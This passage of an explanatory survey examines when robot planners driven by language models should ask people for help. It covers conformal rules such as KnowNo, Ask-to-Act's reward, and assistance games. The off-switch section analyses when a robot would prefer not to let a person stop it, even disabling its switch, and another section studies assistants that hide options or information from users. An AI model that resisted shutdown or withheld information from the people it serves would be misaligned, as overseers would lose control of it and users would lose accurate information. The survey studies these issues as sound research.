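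$$\text{net value of asking} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)] \;-\; c$$

The first term is the reward the robot can expect if it chooses after hearing the reply, and the second is the reward it can expect if it chooses now. If the robot interprets replies correctly, the first is never smaller than the second, because the robot could always ignore the reply. So only the cost of asking can make it a bad idea.

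The developer has to choose the penalty for asking, and there is no obviously right number. A person drinking coffee in the kitchen may not mind a question that would annoy them during a work call. With a high penalty, the robot will rarely ask and will make more mistakes, while a penalty near zero will make it ask constantly.

How well the robot's confidence matches its accuracy matters just as much. A robot that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time may stay silent because it estimates an expected loss of 0.5, when the true expected loss is 3. Lowering the penalty for asking would make it ask in such cases, but also in cases where it is right 95% of the time. Conformal thresholds, which belong to the calibrated-rule view, are meant to correct for this overconfidence from outside the model.

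### Ask-to-Act: training a planner with a price on questions

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in simulation with a reward of this sort in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a person asks for a cup on the coffee table, but the home contains several cups and the person wants a particular one. The cups may differ in colour, location, size or some combination of these. The robot sees only what is in front of its camera, so it first has to explore and then ask yes-or-no questions to work out which cup to fetch.

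Ramrakhya and colleagues call their model a VLA, but it works as a planner. At each step it either names one of 116 skills for the simulator to carry out or writes a question. The questions follow three templates, covering the object's appearance, location and size. A language model with access to the simulator's records plays the person and answers yes or no.

Putting questions and skills in one list of options would bias the planner against asking, merely because questions are longer. A model's probability of writing a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it tends to fall as the phrase gets longer. If every token had a probability of 0.8, a three-token skill would have a probability of 0.51 and a ten-token question only 0.11. Ramrakhya and colleagues correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the two phrases the same score,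 and they report that this made training more stable.

#### The reward

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = 10\,[\text{success}] + 2.5\,[\text{subgoal}] + r_3\,[\text{useful question}] - 0.05\,[\text{question over budget}] - 0.01$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the event happened at that step and 0 otherwise. Picking up the right cup is an example of a subgoal. The amount $r_3$ divides one point among the questions that the task requires, so if it takes three questions to identify the cup, each useful one earns about 0.33. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that could identify the object.

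Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote the lists of subgoals and useful questions before training began. It worked from full descriptions of the home and the object the person wanted, and the robot had neither description. With Llama 3 writing the lists, Ramrakhya and colleagues did not have to collect human demonstrations or write a separate rule for every situation.

These rewards give very little weight to a person's time. A question over the budget reduces the total reward by 0.06, including the step penalty, while success adds 10. Ignoring subgoals and the discount on later rewards, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. In the two-bowl example, a robot with these rewards would ask unless it was at least 99.4% sure.

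#### What the planner achieved

The planner, a vision-language model with only 500 million parameters, trained for 50 million steps in 63 simulated homes. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested it in 20 others. One test used kinds of task familiar from training, and the other used new tasks that called for more questions, for example because there were three or four similar objects to tell apart instead of two. There are no published results for the training homes.

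The comparison methods included GPT-4o given a complete written list of the objects in the home, GPT-4o given a list of only those the robot had found so far, and GPT-4o given camera images. Another method used the same small model as the main planner but trained it to imitate about 40,000 successful demonstrations generated by software.

| Method | Success, familiar tasks | Questions asked per question needed | Success, new tasks | Questions asked per question needed |
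|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, complete list | 56.1% | 3.2 | 47.3% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, complete list and worked examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, partial list and worked examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Small model, imitation | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

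Reinforcement learning did best among the methods without a complete list, by 28 percentage points on familiar tasks and 16 on new ones. (The paper's abstract gives larger margins than these results show.) GPT-4o did even better when it had the complete list and some examples, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in exploring the home and recognising what is there.

The robot asked a lot of questions to succeed. Ramrakhya and colleagues calculated an efficiency score, which gives full credit only for a success with exactly the necessary questions and deducts some for each extra or missing question. On familiar tasks, the planner scored 63.2, well above every other method. On new tasks, it scored 32.4, about the same as GPT-4o with a partial list (32.2). The imitation-trained model, by contrast, asked too few questions on new tasks and usually fetched the wrong thing or failed in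 some other way.

To check that questions were responsible for the result, Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the planner again without the option to ask. Its success rate fell to 33.7% on familiar tasks and 22.4% on new ones, no better than the 37.3% and 23.7% that picking an object of the right type at random and having software deliver it perfectly would have achieved. The results show that a robot can learn what to ask, but because every task in Ask-to-Act requires at least one question, they don't show whether it would stay quiet after a clear instruction.

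Ramrakhya and colleagues' planner learned to ask well only when useful questions earned a reward of their own. When they rewarded only success, with a small penalty per step, the planner never succeeded and never asked anything. A reward for subgoals brought success to 34.9% and 16.5%, still no better than chance, even though the planner asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed on familiar tasks. In theory, a reward for success should be enough to teach a robot to ask, since asking makes success more likely. But the formula for the value of an answer describes what the best policy would do. A robot in training has to find that policy first, and a robot that never fetches the right cup has no success to learn from. A drawback of rewarding useful questions is that the planner learned, in part, to ask the ones that Llama 3 classed as useful.

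Developers can also adjust how often the robot asks questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained versions that could ask one, two or four extra questions without penalty, and both the success rate and the number of questions went up. They suggest that some users would accept more mistakes in return for fewer interruptions. However, their simulation doesn't model a person getting annoyed or leaving the room. They also expect rewards written by a language model to be less accurate once robots can ask any question.

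### Assistance games

During training, Ask-to-Act's reward depends on knowing which cup the person wants, but nobody can supply that information in a real home. In an assistance game, which models this situation, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot has to learn the function from what the person does and says while also trying to earn reward.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games, which count the later benefit of asking a question, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. The paper argues that rating one reply at a time gives the model little incentive to ask a clarifying question, because the benefit comes only later.

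Shah and others argued more broadly for assistance over reward learning, in which a system first estimates the reward and then acts on that estimate. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that teaching by the person and learning by the assistant emerge as optimal behaviour in an assistance game, so neither has to be a separate objective. They also cite *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, in which neural networks trained on such a game learned to seek information and answer questions. This result is more hopeful than that of Ask-to-Act, which failed without a reward for questions, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

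Finding the best pair of strategies in an assistance game is also intractable in general, though Emmons and colleagues point out that it probably gets easier if the person and the assistant share everything they know. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant observes only the person's actions.

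The standard model assumes that people know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, where a robot helps someone who is still learning from experience what they like. Asking questions is less useful to such a robot, because the person may not have a reliable answer yet.

### When a robot has reason to let a person stop it

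*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The third option is much like asking "Shall I heat this bowl?"

Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off. A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

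$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to heating the bowl being worth +10 and 0.3 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 7, because the person would stop the robot in the bad case, so the advantage of waiting is 3. If the probability of the good case rises to 0.95, the advantage falls to 0.5. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive as long as the robot considers both cases possible. A robot whose goal is to do what the person wants, but which is unsure what that is, therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

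Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result depends on there being no penalty for waiting. If each interruption reduces the reward by 1, the robot with a belief of 0.95 does better by going ahead without the person. Weighing interruptions this way keeps a robot from asking trivial questions, but it can also remove the robot's reason to let people intervene.

It depends on the person's judgement as well. With the same payoffs and no cost for waiting, a robot that is 70% sure should wait only if the person makes the right decision more than 70% of the time, and a robot that is 95% sure needs a person who is right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they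 show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, the first term approaches zero, and the robot has no reason to wait for a person who might make a mistake.

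Making robots very unsure of themselves is a poor way to fix this, because a robot that is too uncertain can't choose useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty reduced the value the robot produced, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model. If there were another source, a robot might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

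Later work has kept the idea but questioned the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal distribution and the original model of human error typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's preferences from what the person communicates. The paper finds that when the person is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this. A planner that produces a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty would not meet that condition.

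### When a helpful assistant hides things

Emmons and colleagues show that a robot that shares a person's goals often, but not always, has reason to keep that person informed. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a remote computer, and the installation fails half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a message about the installation, the person does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. With a message, they run it only when the software works and get 0.5 on average. So the best assistant turns on the messages and reveals its own failures. More generally, an assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't know never needs to hide anything.

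An assistant that knows something a person doesn't may need to hide options from them. Suppose a person is choosing a software version, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant can't speak, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A silent robot might likewise put the metal bowls out of sight before someone picks one for the microwave. If the robot could say "the metal ones aren't safe", it wouldn't have to hide them, and Emmons and colleagues prove that free, unlimited communication removes the need to hide options in general. But they add that communication takes people time and effort, and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

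Asking also has a drawback when the assistant wants to learn about the person. In another example, someone is choosing between two computers of the same type, and the assistant makes one look like a different type to see which they prefer, so it can make similar choices for them later. It could ask instead, but Emmons and colleagues are interested in cases with many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden. The assistant loses its incentive to run this experiment if it and the person can communicate freely in both directions, or if the person plays optimally, which may mean sending signals through choices that nobody would naturally make.

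Human error gives an assistant a further reason to withhold information, even if it has no private knowledge. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, the person compares 0 with an average of 4 and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, they sometimes face a close choice between 0 and 1, and get about 3.86 on average. This small difference depends on a mathematical model of error that Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

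They also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. The person and the assistant each knew something about the products that the other didn't. The more the assistant knew, the more products it should hide, up to the point where hiding them wasted too much of what the person knew. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the decision itself.

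Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs from what they see. For example, someone who knows the robot always puts the metal bowls away can infer that the remaining ones are safe. But few people will know their robot's policy that well. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold something and let users override the withholding.

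## The case for a calibrated rule that decides when to ask

A language model's confidence is often misleading, so some researchers want a separate rule with a measured error rate to decide whether the robot goes ahead or consults a person. The model would still propose next steps and score them.

Recent tests give good reason to distrust a model's own reports of uncertainty. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, gave six open vision-language models images from simulated robot failures and asked for the cause, along with a confidence from 0 to 100. When the robot had dropped an object, one model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave a confidence of 50 every time. Another, Cosmos-Reason2, gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Qwen2.5-VL chose "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when that option came last in the list, but for only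 3% to 6% of them when it came first, so its apparent caution was mostly an effect of the option order. These were fairly small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in language-model agents working on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

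### How KnowNo decides

The best-known calibrated rule for robots is KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know", which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses. The planner needs no extra training.

KnowNo begins by turning the robot's next step into a multiple-choice question. The planner receives the person's instruction, a written description of the scene and a few worked examples, and writes four different next steps. Software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. The planner then answers with a single letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score.

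Scoring letters avoids the bias against long sentences that Ramrakhya and colleagues had to correct in Ask-to-Act. In one simulated task, the instructions left the number of objects vague ("a few blocks"). The robot asked for help 79% of the time with letter scores, compared with every time with whole-sentence scores.

Before the robot starts work, its developers collect $N$ scenarios like those it will face and label the correct option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took between an hour and a half and four hours to label. For each scenario $i$, they compute

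$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the score that the planner gave to the correct option $y_i$. The result, called a nonconformity score, is high when the planner thought the right answer was unlikely. If the developers accept an error rate of $\epsilon$, they sort these numbers and take

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } \kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$$

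In a new scene $x$, the rule keeps every option whose score is high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

This is the prediction set. If it contains exactly one option, the robot carries that option out. Otherwise, it turns to a person.

### An example with 19 scenarios

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developers accept an error rate of 15% and have 19 calibration scenarios. Their nonconformity scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.93. Since 20 × 0.85 = 17, the rule uses the 17th smallest score, which is 0.68. An option therefore needs a score of at least 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 to stay in the set.

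The robot now hears "put the bowl in the microwave" in two different kitchens.

| Option | Score with two plastic bowls | Score with a plastic bowl on the left and a metal one on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Put the left bowl in the microwave | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Put the right bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Put the left bowl in the sink | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Put the right bowl in the sink | 0.03 | 0.01 |
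| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With two plastic bowls, two options pass the threshold of 0.32, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. With one plastic and one metal bowl, only the plastic one passes, and the robot goes ahead without asking. If no option reaches the threshold, for example because all five score 0.2, the robot turns to the person but has no options to offer, and the person stops the task.

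The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 19 calibration scenes, the nonconformity score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. In 17 of those places, or 85% of the time, the score is no higher than 0.68 and the correct option stays in the set. This holds even if the planner's scores are inaccurate.

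The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, so the rate with their own set could be lower. By the formula that Ren and colleagues use to correct for this, a set of 19 scenarios leaves a 1% chance that the true rate is below about 63%. With 400 scenarios, there is a 1% chance that it is below about 81%. To be 99% sure of reaching 85% with 400 scenarios, developers would need to calibrate for about 89%. Ren and colleagues make this kind of adjustment so that the robot can keep using one calibration set.

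### Tasks with several steps

If the set at each of three independent steps had an 85% chance of containing the correct option, all three sets would contain it only 61% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because what the robot does now affects what it faces next. If it puts the wrong bowl in the microwave, it has to make its next decision in a situation that the calibration data doesn't cover.

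KnowNo deals with both problems by treating a whole task as one example. The task's score is the lowest score that the planner gave to a correct option at any step $t$:

$$\hat f(\bar x)_{\bar y} = \min_t \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}$$

If the correct options in a three-step task score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task gets the lowest score, 0.4, and its nonconformity score is 0.6. The developers compute the threshold from these task scores, and the robot applies it at each step.

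This works because the lowest score passes the threshold exactly when all the scores do. The robot can't check a whole plan in advance, because it hasn't yet reached the later scenes, but checking one step at a time gives the same result. So in the chosen fraction of tasks, the set contains the correct option at every step. As long as it does, the robot takes the correct step, alone or with help, and stays in the kind of situation the calibration covered. The drawback is that the robot asks more often, because the lowest of several scores is usually lower than a typical one, which lowers the threshold and lets more options pass.

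### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes. The prompt listed only some of those tastes, so the planner had to infer from them where a donut belonged, or ask. They ran 50 trials and accepted an error rate of 25%. In another test, they accepted an error rate of 15% for a mobile robot that fetched, stored or threw away objects in an office kitchen. Its instructions were sometimes clear and sometimes ambiguous or unsafe.

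For comparison, they used a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their scores add up to a chosen total. They adjusted this total so that both rules produced equally good plans and could be compared fairly by how many questions each asked.

| | KnowNo | Simpler rule | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: correct plan | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Sorting: task success | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
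| Sorting: steps with help | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Sorting: trials with help | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Kitchen: correct plan | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen: task success | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Kitchen: trials with help | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0 |

Help nearly doubled the success rate in sorting and raised it by 25 percentage points in the kitchen. Most of that benefit came from asking at all, since the simpler rule did almost as well. Calibration achieved the same result with fewer questions and provided a way to set the error rate in advance. With its total set at the nominal 75%, the simpler rule would have asked for help at 87% of the sorting steps.

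Even so, KnowNo asked for help in 92% of the sorting trials, a high rate for a task with only three pieces of toy food. Ren and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would ask in an ordinary home. In simulation, the help rate was 18% when the instruction used an unusual word, such as "cube" for a block, and 69% when it left a direction open, as in "next to the bowl".

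Ren and colleagues also tried having the planner label its own decision "certain" or "uncertain". This worked quite well at some success rates, but it gave developers no way to choose the rate.

A weaker planner can keep the guarantee by asking more. GPT-3.5 tended to score options D and E above A and B regardless of their content, so it gave many correct options low scores. Low scores in calibration raise $\hat q$ and lower the threshold, so more options survive in each new scene. In an evaluation of the kitchen task without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 and the original planner, PaLM 2, both produced correct plans 87% of the time, but GPT-3.5 got help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2. Even a planner with uninformative scores could meet the same target by asking at every step. The guarantee therefore covers the robot and the person together, and the help rate shows how often the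 robot relies on the person.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about ranks fails if the robot's scenes stop resembling the calibration scenes. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen may later work in a home where the family keeps soup in a teapot. If its planner is confidently wrong there, the old threshold will leave a wrong option as the only choice, and the rule will not detect the error. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) describes such guarantees as collapsing after this kind of shift.

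Rahaman's remedy, for robots that plan their motion in changing surroundings, is to measure something observable, such as traffic density, generate artificial examples for the current value and calibrate on those. The method also allows for differences between the artificial examples and reality. It is hard to think of one quantity that would do the same for kitchens. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) instead describes enlarging the prediction sets enough to cover any shift up to a stated size. In KnowNo, larger sets would mean more questions, and someone would still have to know how much a home could differ from the calibration data.

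Ren and colleagues suggest that future robots could collect calibration data in the user's home, where the user would state what they really wanted. The scenes would be more relevant, but 400 scenes is a lot to ask of a household.

KnowNo also assumes the written description of the scene is correct. If the object detector misses the second bowl, none of the options will include it, and the planner may assign high confidence to the first. In the sorting experiment, the detector often confused dark objects such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting them in the same scene. That is reasonable in a test of planning, but in a home, objects that the detector confuses may appear together.

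In the kitchen experiments, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task 76% of the time, so about one correct plan in eight failed during execution. The plans met the 85% guarantee, but task completion fell short of it. For some of the harder tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the developers even supplied the objects' positions and scripted the movement.

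Finally, the person has to answer correctly. The robot asked in 67% of the kitchen trials, so if people answered one question in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans could fall by up to seven percentage points. When several options are acceptable, the guarantee for longer tasks also requires the person to pick whichever of them the planner ranked highest, which few people would do without being told to.

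The robot also has to understand the answer. Pathak and Krishna tested this with scripted replies about why a robot had failed. When the reply used the words of the listed options, Qwen2.5-VL identified the right cause 79% of the time. When the reply conveyed the same information indirectly, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", it did so only 54% of the time. Another model, Cosmos3-Nano, fell from 77% to 48%, while the accuracy of two others changed little. A robot that reads out a list and accepts only a choice from it avoids some of these errors, but the conversation is less natural.

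### Acting, asking or learning

Asking which bowl to use doesn't help a robot that can't grasp either one. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the calibrated rule to such cases. The options are movements that the robot's own policy has proposed, plus "none of the above".

The policy first generates ten possible movements. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a movement, generates a short video of each. A vision-language model describes each video, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and software merges descriptions that mean the same thing. The vision-language model then scores the remaining descriptions against the instruction, and a conformal threshold determines which ones to keep.

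If exactly one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one option remains, it asks the person to clarify, adds the answer to the instruction and scores the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over and steer it through the movement. These corrections train a small additional network that adjusts the original policy.

Yuan and colleagues found that the vision-language model was overconfident when they simply asked it to choose. In one example, a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed movements go to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole, although the person might be left-handed. The researchers therefore have it list the possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $\mathcal{L}$, estimate how likely each is, and then score each option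 $y$ under each intention:

$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

If the model gives left-handedness a probability of 0.15 (an invented figure), "none of the above" now scores 0.15, because none of the movements would suit a left-handed person. If that passes the threshold, the robot asks. If the person turns out to be left-handed, the robot asks them to show it how to reach the other hole.

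Yuan and colleagues also guarantee that the set contains every option that fits an instruction, whereas KnowNo guarantees only that it contains at least one. If the instruction is "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, KnowNo could pick one without asking, because its set may contain only that bin. Yuan and colleagues' robot would tend to ask which. Asking is safer if the person has an unstated preference, but annoying if they have none.

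The calibration used 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, with an accepted error rate of 15%. In one test, a robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, following 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. On the ambiguous ones, an earlier uncalibrated version succeeded ten times and chose a movement that failed eight times. The calibrated version succeeded 13 times, chose a failing movement twice, and correctly asked for help with the movement in the other five trials.

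After the robot learned from human corrections, it succeeded in 16 of the 20 ambiguous trials, but the number of failed movements rose from two to four and it no longer asked anyone to take over. With so few trials, the rise could be chance. It still shows why a more capable robot isn't automatically safer, since it can attempt more and so can also get more wrong. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the rule after each round of learning because the policy then proposes different movements from those in the old calibration data.

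The system needed less physical help than two alternatives. In the cup task, a person steered the robot about 6% of the time, compared with 10% when the person watched constantly and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single time step of human effort, reasoning that answering is easier than steering. Questions therefore add very little to the measured effort, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the robot would seem to someone who dislikes interruptions.

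The system no longer assumes that movements succeed, but it does assume that the world model predicts their results correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. This is progress because the robot can now recognise some of its limits. However, the world model has trouble with precise contact between objects, and results fell slightly short of the target when the robot had to fit a block into a hole. If the model predicts that the block will slide in and the real one jams, the rule's calibrated choice is based on inaccurate predictions.

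### Starting a conversation from sensor evidence

KnowNo and the system by Yuan and colleagues both hold errors to a chosen rate, but they count a metal bowl in the microwave the same as the wrong brand of cola. They also ignore the burden of asking. Pathak and Krishna's rule considers both how serious a mistake would be and how burdensome a question would be. It applies after a robot has failed at something, when it must decide whether to act on its own diagnosis, consult another sensor or ask a person.

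The researchers first measured whether the robot's sensor data contained enough information to identify the cause of a failure. They deliberately caused thousands of failures in simulation, so they knew the true cause of each, and trained small classifiers to identify it from the sensor data. They counted a classifier's score only if it dropped to chance when they scrambled the labels and held up under new lighting and camera angles, with separate simulation runs for training and testing.

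When an object slipped from the gripper, the force sensors revealed the cause 99% of the time, while the best image classifier identified it 55% of the time. When the robot couldn't find an object, images revealed the cause 91% of the time. For failures in putting an object down, the image classifier was 99.8% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 60.5% from new camera angles because it had learned where the container appeared in the picture rather than what had gone wrong. Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that part of the contrast between sensors comes from the simulation, whose images don't show grip force, weight or friction.

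The decision rule then compares expected costs, as in the earlier example with two plastic bowls, but takes the robot's chance of being right from the model's measured accuracy on each type of failure. In the main version, the right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is correct, the expected costs are

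$$\text{act: } 11 - 10p \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 6 - 1.5p$$

Asking and acting are equally good when the robot's accuracy is $p \approx 0.59$, so it should ask below that accuracy and act above it. If the penalty for a question rises to 6, the robot should ask only when its accuracy is below 0.24, and at a penalty of 10 it should never ask.

None of the models adjusted sensibly to the penalty for asking. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, regardless of the penalty, while Llama 3.2 asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. Yet asking helped. The four models with suitable data reached the right diagnosis 70% to 81% of the time when they asked, but did no better than guessing the most common cause when they didn't.

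Often the robot didn't need to ask a person. Given the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models diagnosed dropped objects better than that guess. If questions carried a high penalty, consulting the sensors first was the best policy for four of the six. A robot that has dropped a bowl may therefore do better to check its own force sensors than to interrupt someone to ask what went wrong.

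The rule is crude because it uses one accuracy figure for a whole type of failure, so a robot that follows it asks about every dropped object or about none. A rule that picked out the doubtful cases would be better, but it would need informative scores, and most of these models' scores carried almost no information. The exception was Pixtral, whose token probabilities captured 56% of the benefit of knowing exactly when to ask. Conformal prediction would not solve this problem, because with uninformative scores it could control the error rate only by asking a great deal.

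Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring a robot's accuracy on staged failures before it enters service, and again whenever the model, the surroundings or the costs change. Their test sets had only 35 or 36 failures per type, all in simulation, and the scripted replies didn't depend on what the robot had asked. Using a single measured number to decide when to ask worked better than relying on the models' own judgement, and that finding matters more than the specific thresholds.

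### Training a planner to ask less

The obvious complaint about calibrated rules is that they ask too often. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, try to fix this by training the planner with the rule in mind. They add a second term to the usual training loss, which only rewards the planner for giving the correct action a high probability:

$$L = L_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{set}}, \qquad L_{\text{set}} = \text{average of } [\,p_y \ge \delta\,]\cdot\max(0,\; p_{\text{rival}} - \delta)$$

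Here $p_y$ is the score of the correct action, $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest score of any other action, $\delta$ is the conformal threshold, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The square bracket equals 1 if the correct action passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, though training replaces this jump with a smooth curve. With a threshold of 0.32, a correct action at 0.5 and a rival at 0.4, the penalty is 0.08. If the rival drops to 0.3, or the correct action falls below 0.32, the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore pushes the planner to rule out alternatives only when the correct action is already in the set.

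Training changes the planner's scores, so Wang and colleagues recompute the threshold at regular intervals. After training, they apply conformal prediction to the finished planner in the usual way.

The test used a language model with 1 billion parameters in a simulated grid world, where the robot turns, moves, and picks up objects such as keys and balls. With a target of 95%, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary training on the tasks reduced the help rate to 12.7%, and the new loss reduced it to 9.7%. Both trained versions completed 98.7% of missions correctly with help. The share of missions with no questions rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. At a target of 85%, the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%.

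Most of the improvement therefore came from training the planner on the task, and the special loss contributed less. Wang and colleagues also ran 80 missions in a different, smaller grid with unfamiliar objects, without recalibrating. The help rate fell from 11.7% to 6%, and the success rate was 98.1%, still above the target. This is encouraging, but the change was fairly mild because the four kinds of mission stayed the same.

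A rule outside the planner is useful partly because the planner can't influence it. Formally, the rule keeps this advantage even if the planner is trained to trigger it less often. If training makes the planner confident in wrong options, its correct options will score badly in the next calibration, the threshold will drop, and the robot will ask more often again. This protection requires calibration scenarios that weren't used in training. Wang and colleagues say that the scenarios used to set the threshold during training need not be the ones used afterwards, but they don't require a fresh set. Reusing the same scenarios would probably leak little information, because training takes only the threshold from them, but a separate set would remove the doubt.

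A harder problem is that the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose one instruction in ten is ambiguous between two bowls, and the planner always picks one with 99% confidence but is right only half the time. If it is right about everything else, with the same confidence, it makes the wrong choice in 5% of all scenarios. That is within an accepted error rate of 15%, so the guarantee holds even though the robot never asks which bowl the person wants. A planner that gave each bowl about 50% would make the robot ask in those scenarios, so overconfidence in this case reduces the help rate without violating the guarantee.

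*CoFineLLM*'s experiments can't show whether training encourages this, because missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" leave nothing for the person to clarify. The planner should be able to resolve every question in that grid world itself, so eliminating questions only helps. When there are two plastic bowls, only the person knows which one they mean. Training the planner to produce a single option in that case could teach it to guess what most people would want.

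Developers could detect this by measuring errors separately for ambiguous instructions, as Yuan and colleagues do, and could calibrate separately for them if necessary. They would need enough labelled examples of each kind, and someone would have to decide in advance which kinds of mistake should have their own limit.

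## The case for separate machinery for speech and movement

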